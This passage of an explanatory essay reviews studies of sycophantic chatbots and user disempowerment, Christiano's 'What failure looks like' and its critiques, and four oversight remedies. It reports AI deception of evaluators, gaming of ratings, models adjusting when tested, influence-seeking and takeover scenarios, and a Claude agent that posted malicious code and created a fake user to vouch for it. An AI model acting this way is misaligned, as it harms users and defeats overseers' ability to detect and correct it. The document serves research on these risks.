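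In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the other two chatbots. They also felt more understood, increasingly so over the three weeks.

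At the end, they rated their satisfaction with their real-life social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. But the difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers found no detectable effect on time spent with other people, on feeling understood by them or on intellectual humility. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three unlabelled styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

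In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe signs of each kind were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users gave a thumbs-up less often than average when they had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it, but more often when they had adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's encouragement. Most users who acted on such beliefs went on believing them. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harms that users have recognised, but they can mistake unrecognised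 harms for successes.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from as many as 32 made little difference to the share of disempowering answers. Selecting by this reward model's scores therefore neither favored the harm nor reduced it much, whereas selecting by the raw thumbs ratings would probably have favored it.

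This study can't establish cause and effect. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in who left ratings or how much users disclosed. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person's decisions over months.

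Two papers from August 2026 address that limitation. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mention of depressive thoughts may seem minor in one session but alarming as part of a trend. It calls for long-term records of people's conversations and measurements of how those people change. Randomised trials can identify causes, but participants drop out and may behave differently if they know that researchers are reading their conversations.

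In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, but they don't report a system trained this way. They also note that when a user rates advice about a quarrel, the rating doesn't represent the interests of the other person in it. None of these studies takes models that differ only in whether their training used immediate ratings and compares their long-term effects on users.

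### "What failure looks like"

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how such errors might add up across a whole society. It begins with the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping him decide whether he should. Anyone can learn to persuade him by trial and error, because his vote soon shows what worked. Helping him requires understanding what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would bring it about. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between persuading and helping, because it can try enormous numbers of strategies for any goal that is easy to measure.

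Reported crime might then fall because people stop reporting it, and advisers might manipulate investors into feeling that their money is changing the world. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand, and they would need automated help that is also optimized for something measurable. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. This scenario combines harmless-looking steps with systems that shape their evaluators' beliefs.

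The essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which the AI has information its evaluators lack. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. Testing whether a system "seems nice" would then reward it for seeming nice. The systems would behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, made recovery impossible.

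*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the slow version is likely enough to worry about. It says the argument for that version depends on machine learning favouring easily measured goals much more than human institutions already do. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson made the related objection that a system that learns by trial and error has to make its mistakes where people can see them. If it reduced crime figures by making the report forms longer, people would soon notice and correct it. It would need many such corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and people could switch it off before then.

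This is a strong reply for mistakes that people can see. But each correction removes only a trick that someone has noticed, so the repeated corrections Hobson relies on also select for tricks that people can't see. In Hobson's own example of traffic lights, the system might learn to cause only those crashes that people would blame on someone else.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the halfway stage was unstable. If people had reasonably trustworthy AI, they would use it to undo the manipulation, and if they had lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose control completely. Christiano agreed that the slow stage might be brief, and said he expected people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

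He has since become much more worried about the near future. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk that AI systems would take control from humans within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton reasoned that training on human ratings rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

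Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public site during a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. The first agent was clearly trying to shape a judge's beliefs, but the example doesn't show that training on scores caused the behaviour.

Tests may not reveal such tendencies. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's point that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want. According to the introduction to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

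### What four remedies can reach

Developers can check results later, prefer actions they can undo, have the agent ask when it is unsure, or limit what it can do in one step. Each of these helps with some kinds of unforeseen harm more than others:

| Remedy | Only the agent foresees the harm | Nobody foresees it | Harmless steps add up | The agent shapes the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed audit | Yes, if auditors can find the harm | Yes, once the harm appears | Yes, if it covers the whole sequence | Yes, if it checks independent facts |
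| Reversible actions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Only if people can undo the total | Only if people still want to undo it |
| Asking when unsure | Yes, if honesty pays | Only if the agent recognises unfamiliar ground | Seldom | No |
| Limits on each step | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No | Limits the damage |

An audit is the only one of the four that can reveal a harm nobody suspected, but it can't do so until the harm has appeared. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one in 1,000 does harm, and the harm takes six months to appear. Auditors who check 1 per cent of actions will then find a harmful one about every ten days. However many actions they check, though, they can't begin until the agent has taken about 1.8 million actions, of which 1,800 were harmful.

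What the auditors measure matters too. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards users' own goals. Measuring regret would identify the messages that people wished they hadn't sent, but it would miss most of the people who acted on false beliefs, because they hadn't come to regret doing so.

To prefer reversible actions, an evaluator only needs a rough idea of how often surprises happen and doesn't have to predict a particular harm. Suppose a permanent change is worth 10 and a reversible version is worth 9. If 2 per cent of such changes cause an unforeseen loss of 100, and undoing the change in time reduces the loss to 5, the permanent change is worth 8 on average and the reversible one 8.9.

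But someone has to notice the harm in time, and undoing the action may not undo its effects. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't take back the replies people had already received from the new version. Many reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop any attempt to remove them.

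Having the agent ask when it is unsure can bring its private knowledge to the evaluator, but ordinary ratings may discourage it from asking. In the bridge example, the agent scores 0.999999 for crossing if it says nothing about the crack. If it reports the crack, the evaluator will prefer the detour, which scores only 0.999. The warning therefore lowers the agent's score by 0.000999, even though the evaluator would want to hear it. A bonus larger than that would give the agent a reason to report the crack, but it would also reward the agent for inventing cracks unless someone inspects the bridge.

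Asking the evaluator does little to prevent gradual harm, because the agent may be quite sure that each step is harmless. An agent that shapes the evaluator's beliefs can also do so through its questions.

Limits on each step keep any single mistake small, whatever its cause, but they can make gradual harm harder to see. If the coding agent split each shortcut into ten smaller ones, the total harm would stay the same, but each one judged alone would do 100 times less harm. A limit on the total would work better. In that example, the best limit is 25 full-sized shortcuts per program, but a developer could set it only after realising that shortcuts were worth counting.
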